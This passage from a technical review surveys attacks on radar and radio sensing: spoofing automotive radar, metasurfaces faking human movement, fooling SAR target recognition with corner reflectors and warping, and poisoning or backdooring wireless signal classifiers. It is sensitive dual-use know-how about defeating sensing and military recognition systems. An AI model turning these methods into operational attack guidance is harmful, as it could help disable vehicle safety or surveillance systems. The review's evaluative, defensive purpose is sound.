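Later work needed less equipment or less knowledge of the radar. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) used a single rogue radar to fake an object's distance and speed together, so that it appeared to move as a real vehicle could. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) attacked automotive-grade radars wirelessly at 76 to 78 GHz. It made several false moving objects appear at chosen angles and used noise to hide real ones.

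Most of these attackers knew the radar's settings in advance. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) built *MadRadar*, a prototype that estimates these settings from the radar's transmissions in real time. In experiments with real hardware, it could add, remove or move objects in the radar's output.

These tests show that false radar measurements are practical, but they are weaker evidence about whether a complete car would crash. The Lincoln also carried cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the researchers fed the driving program the radar's detections. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers and stress that a sensor error causes harm only if it persists after the software combines the sensors' data and completes its later stages of processing. For example, the software may never track a false obstacle that appears in a single frame. A separate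 review of 48 studies, also titled *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), found few attacks on systems that combine sensors and limited testing under real conditions.

None of the car attacks described here depends on a neural network making a mistake. Sun and colleagues state that they attack the radar's physical measurement, not the car's machine learning.

### Surfaces that imitate movement

An attacker can also falsify a measurement without transmitting anything, by using a programmable reflecting surface, or metasurface. This is a flat panel of small elements that change how they reflect radio waves. The panel that Kortz and colleagues used in November 2026 has 256 elements in a 16 by 16 grid. Each element can reflect a wave unchanged or shift its phase by 180 degrees. Switching the elements in sequence makes the reflections vary as if a person were moving.

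The experiment targeted systems that sense people through Wi-Fi at 5 GHz, not millimetre-wave radar. The same principle could apply to radar, but a surface for millimetre waves would need different hardware, and the experiment did not test how well one would work.

The attacker first records the channel during a real event, such as a person walking, and then must find settings that reproduce the recording at each instant. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, too many to try. The researchers trained a network to predict the channel from the settings, then used its gradients to search for settings that matched the recording. The method resembles computing an adversarial perturbation, but the aim is to match a physical measurement rather than change a classifier's answer.

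In one test, the attacker recorded a person breathing ten times a minute and later replayed the pattern with the surface. Three published programs for measuring breathing estimated 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute, although the attacker had not designed the signal for any of them. The attack relied on unencrypted channel reports from Wi-Fi devices, which let the attacker observe the effect of every setting.

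Imitating whole-body movement was harder. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving, and it recognised 92 per cent of genuine recordings. An attacker who could not observe the victim's channel placed an extra antenna in the room, in a position mirroring that of the victim's antenna. The classifier assigned 58 per cent of the resulting imitations to the intended activity, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. When the attacker instead prepared the imitations in a copy of the room, the figure fell to 34 per cent.

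The classifier recognised only 47 per cent of the attacker's genuine recordings from the copied room, so some of the loss came from differences between the recordings rather than from the surface. Shuffling the imitations in time reduced success to about 20 per cent in both cases, so the classifier was responding to the pattern of movement and not just to a disturbance.

A simpler attack can fool a particular program but leave obvious traces. The older RISiren attack switches a surface back and forth between two settings to imitate the Doppler shifts of a moving person. When the researchers reproduced it, the Doppler pattern looked right, but the raw channel jumped between two levels, which does not happen with natural movement. Their own imitation followed the recorded event in both the Doppler pattern and the raw channel. A defender who checks the raw data could catch RISiren but might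 miss a close imitation.

The imitation becomes harder when the victim measures more precisely, uses more antennas or covers a wider band, because one setting of the panel then has to match more values. The attacker also needs physical access to place the panel near the devices. If people or furniture move after the attacker has measured the room, the prepared settings no longer fit. Encrypting the channel reports would stop the breathing attack in the form tested, and hopping to frequencies outside the panel's band would make the panel ineffective while the system used those frequencies.

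### False images from millimetre waves

Airport scanners use millimetre waves because these waves pass through clothing and can produce detailed images. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a hidden transmitter could change such an image. The radar moves across a small area and combines the echoes from 31,250 positions. At each position, the attacker sends a copy of the radar's chirp, with a strength and phase chosen to change the finished image.

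To hide an object, the attacker tries to make the radar produce a blank image. A program calculates the image that the radar would produce, compares it with a blank one, and uses the gradient of the difference to adjust the attacker's signals. This applies the method of an adversarial attack to the step that forms the image, before any classification, so a human guard and an automatic weapon detector would both receive the false image.

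The researchers tested five classical algorithms, which reconstruct the image from a mathematical model of the echoes, and five that use learned components. The table gives the attack's average power as a multiple of the power of the radar's own signal.

| Attack | Classical algorithms | Learned algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the object | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| Replace it with another | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Hiding an object from the learned algorithms took about 20 times as much power as hiding it from the classical ones, and even then the images were less similar to the blank one. When the attack was limited to a tenth of the radar's power, it could still hide objects from most of the classical algorithms, but the learned ones produced images closer to the true object than to a blank.

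This result is surprising because learned systems are usually more vulnerable in this field, but the comparison was uneven. Three of the five learned algorithms worked only on simulated data, so the researchers could not test them on the same measurements. The power figures may also overstate the protection. An attacker with full control could send a signal that cancels the object's echo at every position, which would leave any algorithm with almost nothing to reconstruct. This attack needs the same power against every algorithm, so the attacks that the optimisation found against the learned ones may have used more power than necessary.

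Dorje and colleagues recorded real radar signals and about 40,000 attack signals, then combined them on a computer. Their attacker knew the scanner's position and timing at every moment and, for the most precise attacks, also knew the echoes it received. The researchers could not run the whole attack live because the low-cost radars available to them cannot synchronise closely enough with another transmitter.

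## Misleading target recognition in radar images

Like the airport scanner, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many positions, but it collects them from a moving aircraft or satellite. It can image the ground through cloud and at night. Software then finds vehicles or ships in the image and identifies them. To mislead that software, an attacker has to alter the echoes so that the intended pattern appears after the radar has combined thousands of them.

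### From echoes to an image

A radar measures distance from the timing of its echoes. If its chirp covers a bandwidth B, it can separate objects c/(2B) apart in range. For the 591 MHz chirp used to record MSTAR, the standard public set of SAR vehicle images, that is about 25 centimetres. Separating objects side by side is harder. A one-metre antenna sending 3-centimetre waves has a beam about 1.8 degrees wide, which covers some 150 metres of ground at a distance of 5 kilometres. A tank and the trees around it therefore return one merged echo.

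SAR solves this by moving. As the aircraft flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes differently, and the phase of each point's echo changes with it. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, use a method called back-projection. For a point x on the ground, the program calculates the distance R_p(x) from each antenna position p. It then reverses the phase shift that the round trip would have caused in the received signal E, and adds up the results for all positions and frequencies f:

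I(x) = Σ_p Σ_f E(f, p) e^(j4πf R_p(x)/c)

As in a matched filter, the terms add up to a bright pixel if an object at x reflected the pulses, and mostly cancel if not.

The resolution across the line of sight is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the radar's wavelength and Δθ is the range of angles from which the radar views the scene. For MSTAR, Δθ is about 0.051 radians, or 3 degrees, which gives a resolution of about 30 centimetres. At a distance of 5 kilometres, the aircraft must fly about 255 metres to cover that angle. At 50 metres a second and 1,200 pulses a second, this takes about five seconds and 6,000 pulses.

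### Why a tank looks like a few dots

A flat armour plate reflects a 3-centimetre radar wave almost like a mirror. Most plates face away from the radar and reflect the pulse elsewhere, so they look dark. Strong echoes come from edges and from places where two or three surfaces meet at right angles and send the wave back to the radar. A vehicle therefore appears as a few bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses could not reach. When the radar views the vehicle from another direction, some of these points fade and others appear.

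*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng et al., 2022) uses a standard model that treats the total echo as the sum of echoes from individual "scattering centres". Seven numbers describe each centre: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and with viewing angle.

People find synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images hard to read. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the images record the strength of the echoes and lack the target's colour and complete shape. They are also grainy, because the echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel add up with random phases. An analyst would have to know what every vehicle looks like from every side, so it makes sense to leave the first reading to software. The MSTAR dataset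 covers ten types of military vehicle, recorded in the 1990s. In the usual test, a network learns from images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent of them correctly.

### Changing the pixels

The first attacks on these networks used methods developed for photographs, which alter the pixels of a finished image. They work about as well on current networks. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on eight networks trained on MSTAR, with full access to each. On average, a single gradient step fooled the networks 70 per cent of the time, and repeated steps did so 73 per cent of the time.

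Nobody on the ground can set the value of one pixel in someone else's radar image, because even one small reflector spreads over several pixels, with fainter side lobes, in a pattern that depends on the radar's bandwidth and flight path. In 2018, Goodwin and colleagues altered the simulated radar signal used to form the image, rather than the finished image. They did this to train a more robust network, and did not work out which object or transmitter would produce the altered signal.

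### Patterns that real scattering could produce

Peng and colleagues restricted the search to scattering centres. Their program starts with 100 random guesses, places the new centres on the vehicle or its shadow, and uses the network's gradient to adjust the seven numbers for up to 90 steps. With full access to each of eight networks, the attack fooled them on average 53.7 per cent of the time with one added centre, 77.1 per cent with two and 87.2 per cent with three. The attack was much weaker without that access, and three centres computed on one network, VGG11, fooled the other seven only 33 per cent of the time.

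These perturbations look like radar echoes, but real reflectors could not produce some of them. No pulse reaches the radar shadow, so a reflector there would return nothing. The program also adds the brightness of the new scattering centres to that of the original image. Where real echoes overlap, the result depends on their relative phase, as it does for overlapping signals in a spectrogram, and the pixel can become darker instead of brighter. The program computes new centres for each image, so the attacker would need to know in advance the direction from which the radar will look.

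Other studies tightened the restrictions further. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) places a few false objects on the ground near the target. A Chinese study from 2026, *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法* (roughly, "Generating adversarial examples for SAR images by modulating amplitude"), changes only the strength of scattering centres. It keeps the changes within the radar's dynamic range and checks them by simulating the echoes. This attack succeeded 35.81 per cent of the time on average across ten networks, so physical limits may greatly reduce the attacker's success, although the two studies' tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *A survey of adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reviews this move from the digital domain to the physical one.

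### Corner reflectors

The third step is to specify a real object or signal. The object is usually a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates at right angles to one another. A wave that enters the corner from any of a wide range of directions bounces off all three plates and returns the way it came. Sailors hoist corner reflectors on small boats to make the boats easier to detect by radar.

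Radar engineers describe the strength of an echo by the radar cross-section, the area that would return the same echo if it scattered the incoming power equally in all directions. For a reflector with triangular plates whose edges at the corner have length a, the peak value is

σ = 4πa⁴/(3λ²)

A corner reflector made of triangular plates with 0.3-metre edges has a radar cross-section (σ) of about 38 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. A metal sphere would have to be about seven metres across to return as much. σ grows with the fourth power of the edge length, so doubling the edge makes the echo 16 times stronger. Square plates with the same edge return up to nine times as much as triangular ones.

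### Reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, looked for a layout of corner reflectors that would mislead a network from any side. This is closer to the situation of an attacker who knows that a radar will pass over but not on which course. The study assumes that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications and has a copy of the network. They mainly attacked AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR images, which classified 99.6 per cent of unaltered test images correctly.

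Each reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of the compass, so four of them at right angles cover the full circle. Thirteen numbers describe such a layout: one for the direction of the whole set, and a position and tilt for each reflector. For every candidate layout, the program simulates the echo of each reflector, including all fifteen ways in which a wave can bounce off one, two or three plates. It then forms the radar image and adds it to an MSTAR image taken from the same direction. The aim is to make the network's average loss L over N directions as large as possible:

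max over Θ of (1/N) Σₙ L(xₙ + rₙ(Θ))

Here Θ is the layout, xₙ the vehicle's image from direction n, and rₙ(Θ) the image of the reflectors from that direction. The researchers used a genetic algorithm rather than following a gradient. The algorithm keeps a population of 40 layouts and repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones. It computed each layout from views about 10 degrees apart, and the researchers tested that layout on the remaining images.

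The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network got wrong once the reflectors were there.

| Reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, random positions and tilts | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |
| One, viewing direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, viewing direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

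The last row shows how much earlier studies gained by assuming a known direction. The test in that row was also easier, because the researchers tested each layout only on the image they had used to compute it.

Lemeire and colleagues conclude from the first row that the attack exploits weaknesses in the network and does more than add bright spots. But the control could have been stricter. The random positions apparently came from the whole scene, which is tens of metres across, while every reflector in the one layout the paper lists in full is less than four metres from the centre. Random reflectors on or right beside the vehicle would have been a fairer comparison.

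The layouts sometimes worked well against networks other than the one they were computed on. Those computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Layouts computed on the other networks were usually less effective against networks they weren't computed on, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool throughout.

Several assumptions favour the attacker. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the researchers had to choose a brightness for the reflectors and used half the vehicles' average peak brightness. The simulation leaves out waves that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and it keeps a reflector visible even when the vehicle would block it. All the MSTAR images of one vehicle type show the same scene from different angles, so the test images differ from the training images only in viewpoint. In practice, someone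 would also have to mount the reflectors precisely, possibly on top of hatches or sensors, and adjust them whenever the vehicle moved to new ground.

Lemeire and colleagues validated their attack only in simulation, and no later flight test is known. The 2026 attacks described here also used stored images or simulated echoes. The closest thing to a field trial involved ordinary decoys. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* reports that the company, which operates radar satellites, showed more than a hundred Danish defence and intelligence staff that its images could be used to tell real targets from decoys. This is the seller's own account, and the demonstration did not include an attack on a neural network.

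### Dimming a ship

A transmitter can also change a radar image by inserting a whole false vehicle, much as false-target jamming inserts false echoes, but such vehicles may not be convincing. In *SATEN*, Doom, Szul and Borth found that a network trained on real vehicles did not classify virtual ones accurately. However, its confidence values were enough to identify the spoofed images with over 95 per cent accuracy if the share of spoofed images was known.

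*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) makes a target darker in the radar image. A ship is usually much brighter than the sea around it, so a pattern pasted over it would be easy to notice. The method subtracts a computed pattern from the ship's brightness and ties the pattern's average strength to the brightness of the area it covers.

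They tested the new patch in software on 100 ship images, with full access to the detector. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 97.9 to 37.2, though the paper's text gives the first figure as 96.7. The best of three older patches reduced it to 64.0. But the new patch was sized and positioned using each ship's true location, while the older ones were placed at random, so part of its advantage may come from better placement.

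The patch had mixed results as camouflage. The detector missed 41 per cent of the ships, up from 4 per cent, but false alarms rose from one in about 23 images to one in every image, which an operator might well notice.

The researchers present the patch as a controlled form of jamming. A jammer can only add a signal, so to darken a pixel it has to cancel part of the ship's echo. The result depends on the phase between the two signals. Jamming with half the echo's amplitude cuts the pixel's power to a quarter if its phase is exactly opposite to the echo's. At a phase error of about 76 degrees it has no effect, and beyond that it makes the ship brighter. For a 3-centimetre wave, 76 degrees corresponds to an error of about 3 millimetres in the distance between the jammer and the part of the ship being hidden. The jammer would have to stay within that limit for every bright part of the ship as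 it rolls at sea. The study did not simulate these phase effects or the ship's motion.

### Stretching the ground

The warping attack, from the same group at Fudan University, is the main subject of *SRAW-Attack*. It distorts the image without adding anything to it, like stretching a picture printed on rubber. The program lays a three-by-three grid of points over the image and uses the network's gradient to decide where to move them. The middle point, on the vehicle, can move only slightly, while the eight points on the surrounding ground can move farther. With full access to the networks, the attack fooled the eight tested 78.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 74.1 per cent for the best older method, and the images looked less altered by two of three measures.

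This attack again alters finished images. To produce the effect physically, an attacker would have to shift the echoes of the grass around a vehicle by controlled amounts. Zhang and colleagues call that challenging and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method. The attack is more useful as evidence about the networks, because most of its effect comes from changes to the ground, which should not matter for recognizing the vehicle.

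### Recognising the grass

Researchers have known since 2004 that programs can score well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the test with a modern network. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time. He then did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

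| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the last row, the network had learned from two simple scenes and had to recognise the vehicles in three cluttered ones. Here, removing the background raised accuracy by eight points. The background may do more harm than the table suggests, because the "vehicle only" images still contain some ground. The visible square on ATRNet-STAR is 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle's box is only 45. A large model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images recognised even more vehicles from the background alone (79.2 per cent on MSTAR) and did no better in new scenes.

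The ground in MSTAR images can reveal the vehicle type because each vehicle stood in its own patch of grass. Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness therefore differs between vehicle types, but for each type it is almost the same in the training and test images. When the researchers evened out this ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, although the larger ones still used its texture.

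They also measured how much each part of the image contributes. Let v be the network's score for the correct label when only some parts are visible, with c for the ground, t for the target and s for its shadow. The ground's contribution, known as its Shapley value, is the average gain from adding it to every combination of the other two:

φ_c = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

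The ground accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution in eight networks. In AConvNet, the network that SAIPAS attacked, the ground contributed 36 per cent and the vehicle 45 per cent. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's contribution was negative, so the network did better without it.

Measurements of robustness are hard to interpret when a network relies on the background. Suppose a network recognises a tank largely by the grass around it. A reflector on the turret leaves the grass unchanged, so the network still gives the right answer and appears to resist the attack. Zhang and colleagues call this "negative robustness". It would disappear if the tank moved to a different field, where the network might not recognise it even without an attack.

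Tests can also overstate an attack's effectiveness. A perturbation that disturbs the ground, such as warping or a reflector placed beside the vehicle, may succeed by disrupting a cue that would have been useless outside the data set. A network that had learned to recognise the vehicle itself might be less affected. Researchers could check this by running each attack on two networks, one trained on whole images and one on the vehicle alone, using scenes absent from both training sets. Neither SAIPAS nor the warping study includes that test.

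Defenders can misjudge a target recognition system even when nobody attacks it. Shaya trained a network on 40 types of vehicle at one viewing angle, but on only 30 of them at an angle 45 degrees steeper. At the steeper angle, the network recognised those 30 types 69 per cent of the time, so it would have seemed fairly competent to a user. It recognised the other ten only 9 per cent of the time, and mislabelled nine out of ten of their images as one of the 30.

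## Corrupting what the classifier learns

Adversarial perturbations target a network that has already been trained, but an attacker can also tamper with the examples it learns from. In poisoning, false examples make the trained network less accurate or shift a particular decision. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is harder to notice because the network still classifies ordinary signals correctly. It gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a signal contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

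To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds the trigger to a small share of the training signals and changes their labels to the target label. These signals come from different classes and have little in common except the trigger, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to associate the trigger with the target label. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a clean-label attack as one in which every label stays correct. The attacker can then add the trigger only to signals that belong to the target class.

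Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate and the network's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of signals with the trigger that receive the target label. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on signals without the trigger, and a noticeable drop in it may make the owner suspicious.

### Why radio is exposed

Radio training data take a lot of work to collect. The dataset for *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,650 radar samples of 25 volunteers making six hand gestures. To avoid this work, an operator can take data from users or online platforms, or pay another company to train the network, but any of these suppliers could insert false labels. Anyone can see that a photograph labelled "dog" shows a cat, but false labels are harder to spot in radar data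 because a human checker can't easily tell a heatmap of a pushing hand from one of a pulling hand.

Radio classifiers also learn from signals sent by outsiders. An army that records hostile transmissions for training collects whatever its opponent chooses to transmit, and fast reprogramming leaves less time to check the recordings. Most published backdoor attacks require control of both the waveform and its label, but the opponent usually controls only the waveform, because an analyst or a program adds the label later.

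### Two attacks from 2019

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a phase shift as the trigger. They took 16-QAM signals from a public data set, rotated their I/Q samples by a fixed angle, and relabelled them as 8-PSK. With 100 poisoned signals, 10 per cent of the total, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at every signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) tested, and accuracy on clean signals hardly changed. The attacker had to edit the training data but needed no knowledge of the network, and could later activate the backdoor by transmitting a signal with the same rotation.

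A radio channel also rotates signals by an unknown angle, so a clean signal could arrive looking like a triggered one. The attack presumably works best when the phases in the data set are fairly consistent. The result of one defence is consistent with this. Training on randomly rotated signals lowered clean accuracy from 80 to 52 per cent at an SNR of 10 dB, so the network had apparently relied on absolute phase. Another defence used the network's internal responses to separate clean from poisoned signals with over 98 per cent accuracy. However, its last step was a classifier trained on responses already labelled as clean or poisoned, and a real defender would not have those labels.

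In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) influenced training through radio transmissions alone. In their simulation, a radio shares a channel with another transmitter. At the start of each time slot, the radio measures the received power, and a neural network uses the ten latest measurements to decide whether the channel is idle. From time to time, the radio collects new measurements and retrains the network. During this period, the attacker transmits briefly while the radio is measuring, in slots where the radio would otherwise have sent data successfully. These slots are still correctly labeled idle, so the network probably learns that a high reading can mean an idle channel.

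Before the attack, the radio transmitted in 98 of 500 slots and failed in three of them. After retraining, it transmitted in 158 slots and failed in 62, although the attacker had stopped transmitting by then. The share of successful transmissions fell from 96.94 to 60.76 per cent. Throughput, which the study defines as successful transmissions divided by idle slots, fell only from 98.96 to 87.27 per cent. The 87.27 per cent figure includes eight transmissions that got through in busy slots and would be 80 per cent without them.

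The same brief transmissions did far more damage when the classifier was in use than during training, cutting throughput to 3.13 per cent. Poisoning the training as well lowered it only slightly further, to 2.72 per cent. Poisoning has the advantage that the damage continues after the attacker stops. In an earlier version of the work, *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019), the attacker falsified measurements only during use, despite the title.

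This attacker has to work out the timing of the slots, detect the receiver's acknowledgements, and train a network to predict them. It also has to find out when the radio retrains, by watching for changes in the radio's behaviour. The simulation assumes that the radio somehow knows the true state of the channel when it labels its data. If the radio based the labels on its own measurements, it would label the jammed slots as busy, and the retrained network might transmit too rarely instead of too often.

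The radio can poison the attacker's training data in return by transmitting in some busy slots and staying silent in some idle ones. This raised throughput under the time-of-use attack from 3.13 to 76.04 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the radio's transmissions then succeeded.

### Choosing the trigger with an explanation tool

A fixed rotation affects the whole signal, but a trigger can also occupy only a short stretch of it. In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (March 2026), Salmi and Bogucka looked for the stretch where a trigger would have the most effect. They simulated signals in OFDM, the format used by Wi-Fi and 5G, which spreads data over many narrow frequency bands. Their program divides each 640-sample OFDM symbol into windows of 32 or 64 samples.

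To find the most influential window, the program uses SHAP, an explanation tool based on the Shapley values that Li and colleagues used to measure the influence of the ground in radar images. It replaces a random selection of windows with windows from other signals, half of them from the target class. It then compares the network's score f for the target label with window l left in place and with window l replaced:

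φ_l = average of [f(window l kept) − f(window l replaced)]

The program averages over 100 random selections and 200 symbols per class, and puts the trigger where φ is highest. Before the comparison, it rotates each window to an average phase of zero so that the choice depends on the shape of the signal rather than an arbitrary phase.

The trigger itself imitates the target class. From all the target-class signals, the program takes the chosen window and computes the median μ and the direction p in which the windows vary most. The trigger is a mixture of the two:

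t = α (λμ + (1 − λ)p) / ‖λμ + (1 − λ)p‖

Here λ sets the mixture and α sets the strength. The researchers kept the strength 15 to 24 dB below the level of the signal in that window. The attacker adds t to some of the signals before transmission and changes their labels. The signals then pass through a simulated amplifier and a fading channel before they enter the training set.

Salmi and Bogucka describe the attack as black-box, because the attacker has the training data but does not know the network's design or parameters. But the SHAP calculation needs scores from a trained network. The paper's formula uses the target network, even though the attack is supposed to happen before that network is trained. The attacker could use the training data to train a surrogate network instead, but the paper does not describe one.

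The share of poisoned data is also unclear. The paper gives a ratio of about 4 per cent, calculated as a window of 20 samples out of 512. But its windows have 32 or 64 samples, and 20 is the number of short windows in a symbol. The ratio also describes how much of a signal the trigger covers. The paper does not state what share of the signals carried the trigger and a false label, which is the figure needed for a comparison with the 10 per cent of 2019.

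The table gives the attack success rate against a convolutional network with 11 modulations. Of the two older attacks, the one from 2023 places noise at random positions, and the one from 2024 adds a pair of fixed random patterns.

| SNR | Random positions | Fixed patterns | Position chosen with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
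| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

With little noise, choosing the position brought no advantage over the fixed patterns. The large advantage at −16 dB is hard to attribute to the trigger. The noise there has 40 times the signal's power, so the trigger is at least 31 dB weaker than the noise. An ideal filter that knew the trigger and combined it over all 14 symbols of an example would gain about 30 dB, so the trigger would still be slightly weaker than the noise. The poisoned network may instead have learned to choose the target label for any very noisy signal. The paper does not report how often the network gave that label to noisy signals without a trigger, which would have settled the question.

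Two other types of network were about as vulnerable as the convolutional one, though the attack succeeded against them slightly more often above 10 dB. Salmi and Bogucka plot clean accuracy for all three and report that the backdoor did not reduce it at any SNR. This result means little at −16 dB, where even a classifier without a backdoor is often wrong.

They tried three defences:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would turn every signal into a given label, and flags a label that needs an unusually small one. Its anomaly index has to exceed 2, but it stayed between 0.92 and 1.13.
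- STRIP mixes a suspicious signal with others and checks whether the answer stays the same, as it would if a trigger controlled it. It could barely tell triggered signals from clean ones.
- Activation clustering looks for separate groups in the network's internal responses. It detected 8 per cent of the poisoned signals, compared with 72 per cent for the fixed patterns.

The last result contrasts with the 2019 work and with *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023), which proposed activation clustering as its countermeasure. A trigger built from the target class's own signals may produce internal responses in the classifier much like those of that class.

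### Triggers from an amplifier and a metal plate

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026; first presented in 2025) describes an attack that uses the transmitter's amplifier to create the trigger. The amplifier cuts off any sample above a certain amplitude. The attacker changes the labels of samples that are already close to this limit and raises their amplitude slightly so that the amplifier clips them. In simulation, with 5 per cent of the symbols poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at an SNR of 8 dB. Two older attacks needed 12 and 15 per cent for the same result. Accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about 2 per cent of the unpoisoned network's.

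The same three defences also failed here. The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are identical to those in the March study, including the range of 0.92 to 1.13, even though the triggers are quite different, so it is unclear whether the later paper reports new measurements.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker transmits an imitation of the distortion while someone else is transmitting. The simulation simply adds the two signals, and the paper cites Davaslioglu and Sagduyu for the claim that fading does not matter. But the attacker in that work rotated its own signal, which avoids the phase problem of a separate emitter.

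In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) used a real radar to test a trigger, a thin aluminium plate 5 or 10 centimetres across, taped to the body of a person making hand gestures. The attacker contributes training recordings with false labels, such as pushes labelled as pulls, without entering the operator's computer. The attacker uses SHAP to select the 8 most influential of the 32 frames in a recording, and a simulation of the radar echoes to find the best place on the body for the plate. The attacker then replaces only those 8 frames with ones that show the plate.

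The researchers trained the radar's network in a hallway and attacked it in a classroom. The plate made the network mistake a gesture for the one the attacker intended 84 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when clothing covered the plate. Without the optimised position and frames, the rate was 48 per cent. The success rate rose quickly with the number of poisoned recordings, so the plate alone did not cause the errors.

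These results required an injection rate of 40 per cent, which hardly fits the study's description of an attacker who poisons a "small portion" of the samples. Accuracy on clean samples also fell from 99 per cent to about 95 or 90 per cent, depending on the gestures. An operator who compared the network with an earlier version might notice the drop.

### A backdoor in a downloaded network

An attacker can also corrupt a network that others will build on. Because labelled recordings are expensive, developers of transmitter identification systems increasingly start from a network pre-trained on unlabelled signals and add a small classifier for their own devices. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained such a network so that each of eight noise-like triggers produced a fixed internal output,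 while clean signals produced the same output as before. The attacker would then publish the retrained network as an improved version.

Zhao and colleagues built classifiers on these networks for five sets of Wi-Fi and LoRa devices. Triggers about 22 dB weaker than the signal caused misidentification 73 to 99 per cent of the time. On networks without the backdoor, the same triggers lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. The backdoor mostly lowered accuracy on signals without triggers by less than one point. Retraining part of the network on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor.

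This attacker does not need the victim's data or labels, but cannot know in advance which device a trigger will imitate. The researchers added the triggers in software, so the tests do not show that the triggers would survive transmission.

### What transmission alone can change

Some systems keep learning while in use, which gives an outsider another opening. Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *SATversary*, studied a system that authenticates Iridium satellites by comparing each message's hardware fingerprint with a stored example. It accepts a message if the distance d between the two is below a threshold a. In the version they attacked, it also replaces the stored example if the message differs from it by more than a smaller threshold u:

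u < d < a

An attacker can send a series of messages, each different enough to replace the stored example but similar enough to be accepted, until the stored example matches the attacker's own transmitter. This does not change the network itself. The researchers computed such series from recorded messages and found that a stricter acceptance threshold required more steps. Keeping the real satellite accepted as well was harder, and failed when *a* was below about 0.3.

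The attack needs no false labels, but the attacker in the study had access to the network's parameters and the stored examples. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could insert the messages, and they say it is not yet known whether an ordinary software-defined radio could deliver them.

The table compares the access that the attacks need.

| Attack | How the attacker changes what the system learns | False labels | Also needed |
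|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated signals | Edits the training set | Yes | Nothing further |
| Trigger placed with SHAP | Alters signals before transmission | Yes | The training data and a network's scores |
| Amplifier distortion | Alters signals before transmission | Yes | Ability to probe the amplifier |
| Metal plate | Contributes recordings | Yes | The network's general design |
| Downloaded network | Publishes a corrupted network | No | A victim who adopts it |
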